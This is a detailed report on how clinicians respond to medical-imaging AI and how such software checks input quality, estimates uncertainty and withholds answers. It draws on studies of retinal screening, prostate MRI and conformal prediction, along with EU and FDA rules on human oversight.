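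Some studies probably overstate automation bias because of how they count it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee doctors, counts a response as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even though some trainees would have made the same mistake unaided. The setting matters too, because a written case contains the relevant facts, whereas a doctor with a patient can ask for more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language-model advice use written cases or structured tasks.

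### The missing experiment on poor inputs

None of these experiments measured how often clinicians overrode a confident output based on a visibly poor input. In the mammography experiment and the language-model trials, the researchers supplied the errors. In the aneurysm study, the false marks pointed to normal anatomy. The X-ray network probably struggled because the hospital's images differed from those it was trained on. There is therefore almost no direct evidence on how clinicians respond when the input itself is at fault.

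The results may not carry over, because a visible defect could push clinicians either way. It warns them that the output may be wrong, but it also weakens their own reading, which makes the software's answer harder to check and more tempting to accept. Whether they should override depends on who is more accurate on poor scans. In the invented example, the doctor was right more often than the software on these scans. If she were right on 55% of them and the software on 65%, she would do better to follow it.

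An experiment could separate these effects by giving readers the same wrong advice on clean scans, visibly degraded scans, and degraded scans that software had cleaned up. If readers overrode the advice more often on the visibly degraded scans than on the cleaned-up ones, the difference would measure how much the cleaning reduced their overrides.

The nearest existing evidence comes from interviews with 16 clinicians in *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025). They worked at two English hospitals that had tried EchoGo Pro, software that interprets stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans that show how the heart copes with stress. Image quality was a constant problem because the software often rejected images that clinicians felt they could read, so the clinicians learned to submit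 only their clearest ones. The interviews therefore provide little evidence of how they would have treated a confident answer based on a bad image.

### Good advice ignored

In the same interviews, the clinicians described the opposite of automation bias. When EchoGo Pro's result differed from their own reading, they first thought the software was wrong. "Effectively, we're the gold standard," one said. They recalled scans that the software had reported as normal or low-risk although they had seen signs of disease. They sent those patients for further tests, which confirmed significant coronary artery disease, and one patient was referred for bypass surgery.

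These clinicians were unusually well placed to override the software. They had the original images and the patient's history, and they had watched the patient during the test. The software's report arrived at least 20 minutes later, often after they had given the patient a diagnosis. They also knew that they were legally responsible. The mammography readers, by contrast, had only the images and the suggested rating.

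The clinicians couldn't recall a case in which the software had found disease that they had missed. This is limited evidence that no such cases occurred, because when a clinician considers a scan normal and dismisses the software's alarm, the patient may never have the test that would prove the software right. A mistaken dismissal would then go unnoticed unless the patient later became ill. By contrast, the clinicians' own correct alarms led to tests that confirmed them.

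Doctors also gain less from language models than they could. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may not have asked the model the right question, so that gap doesn't prove that they rejected good advice.

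In the X-ray study, students still gave the opposite answer 43% of the time after seeing a correct AI diagnosis, and radiographers did so 35% of the time.

Routine care may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the researchers tried to tell, from doctors' notes alone, which doctors had received the chatbot's help. They did little better than chance, and they regard this as compelling evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot's assessments. But the result would be the same if the doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot, and it doesn't show how doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

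*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, names both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion. The students in Rainey and colleagues' study showed both, often following wrong advice and often rejecting right advice. The network in that study was unreliable but still raised overall accuracy by 4.4 points among students and 7.5 among radiographers. Telling clinicians to trust AI less would make them follow wrong advice less often but reject right advice more often, so they need some way to tell which outputs to doubt.

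A Belgian radiologist told Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." The radiologist was one of 11 physicians interviewed in late 2025 for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The physicians saw the most value for AI in "gray zones", the cases where they themselves are unsure, but they also had the least confidence in its answers in those cases.

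This evidence comes from interviews with a few people at one stage of one field, so it shows how the problem feels to a radiologist but not how many products behave this way. EchoGo Pro did reject images, which annoyed its users. But the interviewees' complaint fits the aneurysm detector described earlier, which accepted every scan at every radiation dose.

### Oversight in EU law

EU and US law both rely on a professional who can judge the output. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification. Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions stating the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits,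 stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

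The experiments suggest that these duties will help less than their wording implies. Every participant was free to reject the AI's answer, and many still followed it when it was wrong. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had received far more instruction about AI's weaknesses than a warning in a manual provides. In the X-ray study, a heatmap for interpreting the output made readers perform worse on abnormal examinations.

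A hospital can also learn from the instructions required under Article 13 that movement lowers a product's accuracy, but those instructions don't identify which patients moved. A doctor who sees only a cleaned-up image won't know that the warning applies.

### The US test of independent review

Under a 2016 US statute, decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is meant to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's earlier interpretation of the criteria, from 2022, drew criticism.

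The FDA's current interpretation is in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, which replaced a version three weeks old. *Clinical Decision Support Software* confirms that software which processes or analyses a medical image fails the first criterion and remains a device. This covers enhancement, measurement and the detection of abnormalities, so it includes most of the imaging software described so far. The maker of such a product can't avoid device regulation by arguing that a radiologist will check the result.

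For other software, FDA interprets independent review fairly strictly. It counts both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared as automation bias. Because FDA says urgency makes this bias worse, it still treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device. A program that advised on the breathless woman's treatment in the emergency department would probably remain a device for this reason.

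FDA also recommends that the output show the clinician what is known and unknown about the patient, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". This would address the first condition for an override better than anything in Article 13, because it concerns the individual case. But the guidance isn't binding, and this recommendation is for software that seeks to stay outside device regulation, so it doesn't cover imaging products, where corrupted inputs are especially common.

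Qazi and colleagues' trial is a fair test of the idea behind the fourth criterion. The doctors had about 12 minutes per case, could use other sources, and didn't have to consult the AI at all. These are better conditions for independent review than many clinics offer, and wrong advice still lowered the doctors' scores. Doctors might do better with a product that displays its inputs and sources as FDA recommends, but the trial didn't test one. But the criterion depends on what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do, and a maker can sincerely intend them to be able to review the advice even if most of them don't.

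The clinician remains responsible in any case. One radiologist whom Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed described the tension of being liable for a system that doctors can't modify or audit.

Under the US rule on images, FDA counts a radiology report, or a summary of what detection software marked, as ordinary medical information. A program that reads "nodule, 7.6 mm" in a report and recommends a follow-up interval can therefore qualify as non-device software if it meets the other criteria. FDA recommends that the program's inputs omit nothing material, but a doctor could check the full basis for the recommendation, both the report and the guideline, without learning that the patient moved during the scan.

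## Checking inputs before they are analysed

Software can check an input for defects such as movement before the analysis starts, while evidence of them still exists. This check, called a quality gate, accepts the input, rejects it or asks for a repeat.

### Five steps from file to decision

For the breathless woman's CT angiogram, a complete gate would work through these steps:

1. *Confirm the file.* The program checks that a scan arrived, that it is a chest CT with dye, and that the name and date match the request. This step would prevent reports on missing images, which vision-language models often fail to notice by themselves.
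2. *Check coverage.* Her scan has to run from the top of the lungs to the base. The eye-screening product IDx-DR needs four photographs, two centred on the macula (the area of sharpest vision) and two on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.
3. *Score quality for the task.* The program rates sharpness, movement or dye and compares the result with a threshold for this particular diagnosis.
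4. *Look for out-of-distribution inputs,* meaning inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained. A sharp, complete scan of a patient with one lung could pass every earlier step and fail here.
5. *Accept, repeat or refer.* A repeat makes sense if a second attempt could go better. Otherwise the case goes to a person.

The image quality check has to run before AI reconstruction or enhancement. Those steps may remove the smears that show a scan is poor, and a later check would then accept a scan it should have rejected.

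Products also differ in what they do after a failed check. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) reports on two products tested on the same 1,716 patients. IDx-DR gave no result when image quality was too low. RetCAD recommended excluding one or both eyes of 120 patients but scored those eyes anyway. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* describes a system tested in Dominica that prompts the user to retake a poor photograph but still grades every image. A score for a flagged photograph is safe only if the person who receives it also receives the flag.

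### Who decides that an image is ungradable

Image-quality gates are usually trained on images that people have labelled, and the labelling rules vary. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes graders in India who accepted a retinal photograph if at least 80% of it was visible and the blood vessels were clear up to their third branch. In the Danish general practices mentioned at the start of this report, two specialists scored each photograph from 1 (perfect) to 3 (ungradable).

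The Danish specialists agreed on 89.2% of the images. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most photographs were fine and the two would have agreed on about 77% by chance. Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.892 - 0.77}{1 - 0.77} = 0.53$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers counted an image as ungradable when the specialists disagreed. The figures in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* imply that the specialists disagreed on about 40 of the 68 ungradable images and both rejected the other 28 or so. With the opposite rule for ties, the ungradable rate would have been about 8% instead of 18.6%, so the choice of rule also affects which images a gate trained on such labels learns to reject.

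Whether a photograph is good enough depends on what it will be used to diagnose. *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* (Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez et al., 2025) reports a test of software on 435 new patients at an eye hospital in Mexico City. The software could check 90.8% of them for retinal disease, but it could measure the cup-to-disc ratio in only 61.6%. That ratio compares the height of the hollow in the optic disc with the height of the whole disc, and a high value suggests glaucoma. Measuring it requires a clear edge around the hollow, whereas a large bleed elsewhere in the retina may show up even in a mediocre photograph.

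The PI-QUAL scale formally rates the quality of a prostate MRI scan by how well it shows normal structures. A European working group explains how to use it in *Prostate MRI quality improvement* (Dias, Barentsz and colleagues, 2026). A scan with the lowest score, 1 out of 3, shouldn't receive a cancer-suspicion score, but doctors can still aim a biopsy at a large tumour if one is plainly visible on the scan.

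Dias and colleagues also warn radiologists against giving unreadable scans a suspicion score of 3, which is meant for doubtful findings. Following this advice keeps unreadable scans separate from borderline cases, whereas a classifier's score of 50% could mean either.

### What rejection cost patients in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known field test of an automated check on image quality. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using Google software to look for diabetic eye disease. The software rejected photographs below a quality threshold. According to the 2020 article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the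 images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% for the Thai deployment.

At first, patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some had no car or struggled to get time off work. Nurses who thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye considered the trip pointless, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures so they would be accepted. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

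*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the accuracy study that ran alongside this work, reports that 31.5% of 7,651 patients were referred. That figure combines eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it can't show how many journeys were due to poor images.

### Ungradable images in recent screening

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 still report very different rates. The table combines the Danish, Indian and Mexican results with those for IDx-DR and RetCAD. Some of the photographs date from 2022, so current versions of the products may behave differently.

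| Setting | Rejected or flagged by the software | Ungradable according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Danish general practices | None | 18.6% of images |
| Health centre in Punjab, India | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% of eyes |
| IDx-DR | 25.5% of patients | Not given |
| RetCAD, same patients | 7.0% of patients | Not given |
| Mexico City, retinal disease | 9.2% of patients | 76.9% of those the software rejected |
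| Mexico City, cup-to-disc ratio | 38.4% of patients | 21.4% of patients |

Whether a patient's photographs pass a quality check can depend as much on the product as on the photographs. In the same group, IDx-DR rejected over three times as many patients as RetCAD flagged. These checks can also reject usable photographs or accept unusable ones. In Mexico City, the software gave no cup-to-disc ratio for many patients whose photographs all three ophthalmologists could use, while in Punjab it accepted nearly everything.

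The Punjab gate caught only 4 of the 50 eyes that graders considered ungradable. It agreed with the graders on 93.3% of all eyes, but a program that accepted every photograph would have agreed on 92.7%. Duggal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69 for image quality, which seems too high because their counts for the whole period give about 0.14.

Input checks may also reject far fewer patients in a trial than in ordinary use. IDx-DR could grade 96.1% of the 900 patients in the trial that led to its US approval, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026). Only 66.7% of the 1,716 patients in the routine group got a result, because the rest had missing or poor photographs. Pupil-widening eye drops probably explain part of the gap. *Risk factors for nondiagnostic imaging in a real world deployment* (2024) notes that the trial had a standing rule for using them. It also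 looks for ways to predict which patients will need the drops, so that clinics can give them before the first attempt at imaging.

### Rejected patients are different

Some retinal photographs fail quality checks because the camera lens was dirty or the room was too bright, but others fail because of the patient's disease. Bleeding inside the eye or a cataract (clouding of the eye's lens) can block the camera's view of the retina. Dropping these patients from a screening programme excludes some of the people it was meant to find.

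In Mexico City, Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues compared patients for whom the experts could establish a reference cup-to-disc ratio with those for whom they couldn't. First-year residents who had examined the patients in person made the diagnoses.

| Residents' diagnosis | No reference ratio | Reference ratio available |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal detachment | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Bleeding inside the eye | 7.5% | 1.5% |
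| Disease from severe short-sightedness | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Cataract | 9.2% | 7.2% |

A detached retina can cost a patient the sight of that eye, and it was over eight times as common where the photographs had failed. (The paper presents these figures as shares of patients, but some of them don't fit the number of patients and may be shares of diagnoses. The contrast is large either way.)

The platform also uses failed photographs as evidence. It reports a possible clouding of the eye if a patient is at least 60, has blurry vision and has no usable image. This is one of several rules that together flagged only 14 of the 40 patients with a cataract, along with 35 patients without that diagnosis. In Punjab, 21 of the 50 ungradable eyes had cataracts, but none of the four eyes that the software rejected did.

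### Switching the gate off

Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues also ran the Mexican software without its quality check for the optic disc, and it produced a cup-to-disc ratio for 96.8% of patients instead of 61.6%. The experts had a reference ratio for some of the additional patients, so the researchers could compare the software's ratios with the experts'.

Among these patients, specificity was 80.3%, compared with 91.0% for patients with good images. Sensitivity was almost the same (66.7% against 67.4%), although the first figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 47% to 86%. The gate therefore seems to have prevented false alarms more than missed cases. A looser threshold might be worth trying in a screening programme that can accept some unnecessary appointments, and the researchers suggest adjusting the threshold.

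For photographs that the experts couldn't grade, there is no reference against which to check the software. Its ratios for these patients matched the residents' measurements less closely (a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.54 for good images). Errors in either the software's ratios or the residents' measurements could explain the difference.

### Ninety per cent, or fifty-four

A screening programme's results can depend more on how it handles rejected images than on how accurate its software is. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The photographs of 200 people are ungradable, and 40 of those people have the disease. The software detects 90% of the other 60 cases, or 54.

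If the programme drops the 200 people with ungradable images, it finds 54 of the 100 people with the disease. A study that leaves out those images will still report a sensitivity of 90%. If the programme refers all 200 and specialists recognise every case, it finds 94, but it also sends 160 healthy people to an appointment.

There are other options. For the last two rows of the table, we assume that a repeat photograph succeeds for half of the 200, that the disease is equally common in both halves, and that the software clears 90% of healthy people on good photographs. On poor photographs, it detects 60% of people with the disease and clears 80% of healthy people.

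| What happens to the 200 people | Ill people found, of 100 | Healthy people referred from the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 54 | 0 |
| All referred | 94 | 160 |
| Photographed again, failures referred | 92 | 88 |
| Analysed anyway | 78 | 32 |

Repeating the photograph nearly halves the unnecessary referrals but results in two missed cases. Analysing the poor photographs is a worse compromise than it looks, because the 16 ill people among the 200 who receive a negative result have no reason to come back, unlike the people whose photographs the gate rejected.

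Repeating a screening that produced ungradable images often gives a usable result. In older Scottish data, 3,567 people had ungradable images at their first screening. At their next screening, 61.6% had no diabetic eye disease, 10.0% had some and 28.4% still had ungradable images, according to *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*. People with ungradable images were 72 on average, older than those whose screening succeeded.

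The figure of 94 also depends on people keeping their appointments. The Punjab programme referred 64 participants for disease rather than poor images. Researchers reached 28 of them by phone a month later, and only 9 of those 28 had followed the referral advice. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. If a third of the people referred in the example attended, about 31 of the 100 with the disease would reach a specialist.

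Many published accuracy figures correspond to the 90% in this example. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024), which compared IDx-DR and RetCAD, excluded 107 of 865 patients because of image quality before calculating any results. A 2026 study from Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, evaluated detection among participants with gradable images. The review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier count of nearly 31 studies that had excluded ungradable images. Excluding them is a fair way to test a classifier, but a clinic also needs to know how many patients were excluded and how ill they were.

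### A ruler beside a mole

The fourth step of the gate, finding inputs unlike the training data, is harder than it sounds. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested 16 detectors on easily visible artefacts. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without annotations, then showed them 478 images that had one or the other. They also made a copy of each image with the artefact painted over, using pixels from the same image, and compared the two versions to see whether the artefact had changed the diagnosis.

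Some detectors use the network's confidence and treat a low score as a sign of a strange image. Others ignore the answer and measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \min_y\,(z-\mu_y)^\top\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(z-\mu_y)$$

In this formula, *z* is the list of the image's features, *μ_y* is the average list for training images with diagnosis *y*, and *Σ_y* describes how much those features normally vary. If a single feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the average and has a distance of 9. If the standard deviation were 6, the same image would have a distance of 1 and would not be flagged.

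The table gives the AUC for one detector of each type, over both datasets and two networks. A value of 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Spotting images with the artefact | Spotting wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.49–0.56 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73–0.77 | 0.52–0.62 |

Confidence-based detectors depend on unusual images lowering the network's confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that a ruler in the image could instead raise it, perhaps because the markings resembled patterns associated with one diagnosis in the training images. Distance-based detectors were better at finding rulers and annotations, but distance was a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was right. This makes sense because a ruler beside a mole makes the picture unusual without hiding the mole. A check that rejects every such photograph will turn away many patients whose images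 the software could have read correctly.

Another drawback of filtering by confidence was that, among the images with artefacts that passed, the network got a larger share right only because of the artefact. Those answers count as correct in a test, but relying on artefacts would fail at a hospital where rulers appear beside different kinds of mole.

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both types of detector, one after the other. In their test, the predictions that passed both were more accurate and depended less on artefacts, but more images were rejected. If each detector independently rejected a quarter of good images, the two together would reject 44%. Their experiment covered only two datasets and two kinds of artefact, so the figures may not apply to other data. Their warning against relying on one method is consistent with the 2026 blood-smear comparison described earlier, in which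 the most reliable method depended on the type of corruption.

### Quality scores without clinical proof

Hospitals can buy AI platforms that score the quality of prostate scans. Dias and colleagues write that nobody has clinically validated whether these scores affect how well hospitals scan the prostate or how consistently they report the results. Automated tools can match human ratings about as well as human raters match one another, but this shows only that the software reproduces their ratings. A validation study would need to show that hospitals using the scores produce better scans or miss fewer cancers.

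The right threshold for image quality is also unknown. Dias and colleagues consider it well established that image quality affects human readers, but think its effect on diagnostic AI has not been studied enough. They expect the software to need better images than people do, because experienced readers can make up for some defects. If so, a quality check with a threshold based on human reading would accept scans that a radiologist can interpret but the software can't.

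Hospitals can also reduce the number of scans that would fail a quality check. In a study of 41 centres in 18 countries, 97% of the scanners reached optimal quality after minor changes to their settings. A US programme that improved protocols, patient preparation and staff training raised the share of good prostate scans from 67% to 87%. Experienced technologists judge these scans about as consistently as radiologists do. Dias and colleagues want technologists to have the authority to repeat a bad sequence while the patient is still on the table.

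## Estimating uncertainty and withholding an answer

A quality gate checks an image before the software has drawn any conclusion from it. A scan that barely passes is then analyzed in the same way as a perfect one, although a smear in it may ruin one finding but not another. Developers therefore also try to measure how uncertain each answer is. If the uncertainty is too high, the system can abstain, which means it gives no answer and passes the case to a person.

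### Rescaling, dropout and ensembles

Temperature scaling, the correction described earlier that divides all raw scores by one number, takes the least computation. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, used a similar method that gives each raw score its own multiplier and constant. It cut the expected calibration error from 0.029 to 0.014. But rescaling adjusts the scores without analysing the scan again. With two possible answers, temperature scaling also keeps all cases in the same order, so a blurred scan that scored higher than a sharp one will still score higher afterwards.

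Other methods produce several predictions for the same input. Developers train many networks with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one feature. They can leave dropout on after training and run the same scan 20 or 30 times, each time through a slightly different network. An ensemble instead uses several separately trained networks.

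A common measure of their disagreement estimates the model-uncertainty term of the formula in the first section:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where *p_m* is the probability from pass or network *m*, *p̄* is the average of all *M* probabilities, and *H* is entropy. If four networks all give an embolism a 50% chance, the average has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each network, which makes the disagreement 0. If two give 99% and two give 1%, the average is still 50%, but each network has an entropy of only 0.08 bits and the disagreement is 0.92. The networks in the second case have learned different rules.

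Dropout and ensembles are much worse at measuring uncertainty that comes from the input. If blur has erased a small clot, and every network has learned that scans without a visible clot are negative, they will all predict "no embolism" and their disagreement will be close to zero. A poor scan can still raise disagreement if it looks unlike the training images, so these methods are better at detecting unfamiliar images than missing information.

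Ensembles also take more computing. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) needed about 29 hours of computing to train each network and stopped at three. Dropout needs only one network, but according to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), it tends to mark large areas as somewhat uncertain instead of pinpointing errors.

### Drawing several scans from one

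To measure input uncertainty, software has to vary the input. A generator can produce several images that fit the same measurements, and the software then runs every later step on each image and reports how much the results vary.

Take the woman's nodule, with the invented rule that 8 mm needs a follow-up scan. Suppose the generator draws 20 plausible images and the nodule reaches 8 mm in seven of them. The report can then give a 35% chance that she needs a follow-up. If the hospital adds an uncertainty score only at the last step, the measuring program receives one clean image, in which the nodule has a crisp edge and measures 7.6 mm. Thirty dropout passes might all give between 7.5 and 7.7 mm. The program reports "below threshold" with near certainty, because the doubt disappeared when the reconstruction settled on one image. (The variance formula from the first section has trouble with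 thresholds, but counting doesn't.)

Every program should process the same sampled image before any of them moves on to the next. That way, if a smear misleads both the clot finder and the nodule program, they will go wrong in the same runs, and nobody will mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

Twenty draws are enough for a 35% chance but not for a small one. A lesion that appears in 1% of the plausible images will be absent from all 20 draws 82% of the time. The generator can also produce only the kind of anatomy it was trained on, so if that was healthy anatomy, its images may all show a healthy patient.

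*CUTE-MRI* used this method to decide when a scan could stop. The researchers took complete knee and heart scans, hid most of the measurements, and revealed them in stages until the estimate seemed precise enough. At first the system's ranges were far too narrow. It stopped every knee scan at the earliest point, 32-fold acceleration, and its range for cartilage volume contained the true value in only 17.6% of cases. Its range for the heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, contained the true value in 20.0% of cases. The ranges appear to have extended one standard deviation each way, which would contain the true value about 68% of the time if the errors were normally distributed.

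Part of the missing uncertainty probably came from the segmentation network, which stayed the same in every run. An ensemble of five such networks would include some of it, but would need 100 runs for each measurement instead of 20. Speed may not be a major obstacle, since the existing system took under 4.5 seconds for a whole knee.

*Information-Theoretic Optimization for Task-Adapted Compressed Sensing Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) found that sampled outlines varied more when the scanner collected less data. *Uncertainty Propagation for Echocardiography Clinical Metric Estimation via Contour Sampling* (2025) starts later in the pipeline, drawing several plausible heart outlines on a finished ultrasound image and calculating the clinical measure from each. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about the outline, but not uncertainty that an earlier step removed from the image.

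### A guarantee for the average patient

Conformal prediction corrects uncertainty estimates with a record of past errors. In *CUTE-MRI*, the researchers set aside *n* calibration cases with known answers and calculated how far off each estimate was, counted in its own predicted standard deviations. They sorted these scores and took the *k*-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

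and *α* is the miss rate they would tolerate (the brackets mean "round up"). Every new patient's range then extends that many predicted standard deviations each way. When the output is a diagnosis, the method gives a set of answers instead of a range, such as "embolism" alone or "embolism or no embolism". In both cases it guarantees that

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where *Y* is the truth and *C(X)* is the range or set for input *X*. The share of cases in which the truth falls inside is called the coverage.

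The guarantee holds however bad the network is, but it assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the *k*-th smallest calibration score is at least *k*/(*n* + 1).

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble those used for calibration, and a new hospital can break this assumption. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks on tissue slides from three clinics. Coverage met its target on test images like those in training but fell short on slides from two other clinics until the researchers recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new source. Coverage also fell short when they changed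 only the proportions of the diagnoses.

Conformal prediction can also fall short of its target coverage when there are too few calibration cases. In *CUTE-MRI*, it raised coverage to 61.1% for knees and 85.7% for hearts, still below the 90% target. The researchers had only five calibration subjects for hearts, so the formula called for the sixth smallest of five scores, which does not exist. With five cases, the method can guarantee at most 5/6 coverage, or 83%. The researchers suspect that the calibration and test subjects differed. The stopping rule may also have contributed, because the guarantee applies to a scan of fixed length, while the rule stops the scan when the range happens to be narrow. Even so, the correction made knee scans continue to 4.35-fold acceleration on average and reduced their volume error at stopping from 0.91 to 0.42 cm³.

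Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose a hospital asks for 90% and gets it like this:

| | Good images | Poor images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Truth inside the set | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 (90%) |
| Truth outside the set | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The software achieves its promised 90% coverage overall. But a doctor with a poor image sees "90%" when the correct figure is 70%, and the one-fifth of patients with poor images account for three-fifths of the misses. If the share of poor images rises to 35%, as in the Boston chest scans, overall coverage drops to 86% even though coverage within each group stays the same.

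Researchers have found the same pattern between groups of patients. On skin images, Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage exceeded their target for ordinary moles but fell below it for every other diagnosis, including melanoma. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), which studies predictions of how brain structures change over time, reports low coverage for Black and Asian participants and for people with mild cognitive impairment.

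### Calibrating good and poor images separately

The obvious remedy is to split the calibration cases by image quality and run the procedure on each group. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) notes that separate calibration gives each group its own exact guarantee if the groups don't overlap. Patients with poor images then get appropriately wider ranges or larger sets. This works only if the quality score stays with the image through the last step, and the score is lost if the gate passes on only "accepted".

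A separate guarantee for each group also takes a lot of data. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine cases per group, and with only nine, the worst error sets the range for everyone in the group. With 100, the coverage a hospital gets is still typically about 3 points above or below the target. If a fifth of scans are poor, collecting 100 poor ones means going through about 500 scans. Someone must then establish the right answer for images that are hard to read, perhaps from a repeat scan or from what happened to the patient later. Splitting by scanner and age group as well multiplies the work. Mehrtens and colleagues mention a debate about whether so much labelled data would be better used to train the classifier.

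*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that calibrating each subgroup separately sometimes improved coverage for subgroups, but often made the prediction sets much larger and the results less stable across random data splits. When there are only two possible answers, a larger set contains both, which means "cannot tell". That result helps only if the next step accepts it as an input.

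### When the software should stay silent

A developer might let the software answer only when the conformal set contains one diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues advise against this because the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those cases separately. With two possible diagnoses, a program can reach 90% coverage by giving both for 90% of patients and a single wrong one for the other 10%, which makes every definite answer it gives wrong.

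Selective prediction, which *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* traces back to an analysis by Chow, deals with the question directly. The software ranks cases from most to least certain and answers only the first part of the list. Confusingly, researchers call the share of cases it answers the coverage too. The risk at coverage *c* is the share of those answers that are wrong:

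$$R(c) = \frac{\text{wrong answers among the cases answered}}{\text{cases answered}}$$

Plotting *R* against *c* gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 scans, a risk of 10% at full coverage. If only 21 of those errors are among its 700 most certain answers, the risk at 70% coverage is 3%. With a useless uncertainty score, the risk would stay at about 10% however many cases the software declined.

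The curve shows which trade-offs are available, and the choice among them depends on costs. Let *p* be the chance that the software's answer is wrong, *q* the chance that the person who receives the referral is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *F* the cost of the referral. The software should answer only if

$$p\,E < F + q\,E, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{F}{E} + q$$

Suppose missing an embolism is 100 times as bad as needing a radiologist's review, and the radiologist misses an embolism in 1% of the cases she reviews. The software should then withhold a "no embolism" answer and send the scan to her if the answer has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If a false alarm is only 10 times as bad as a review, and she raises one in 1% of cases, the limit for an "embolism" answer is 11%. The software therefore needs a separate confidence threshold for each answer.

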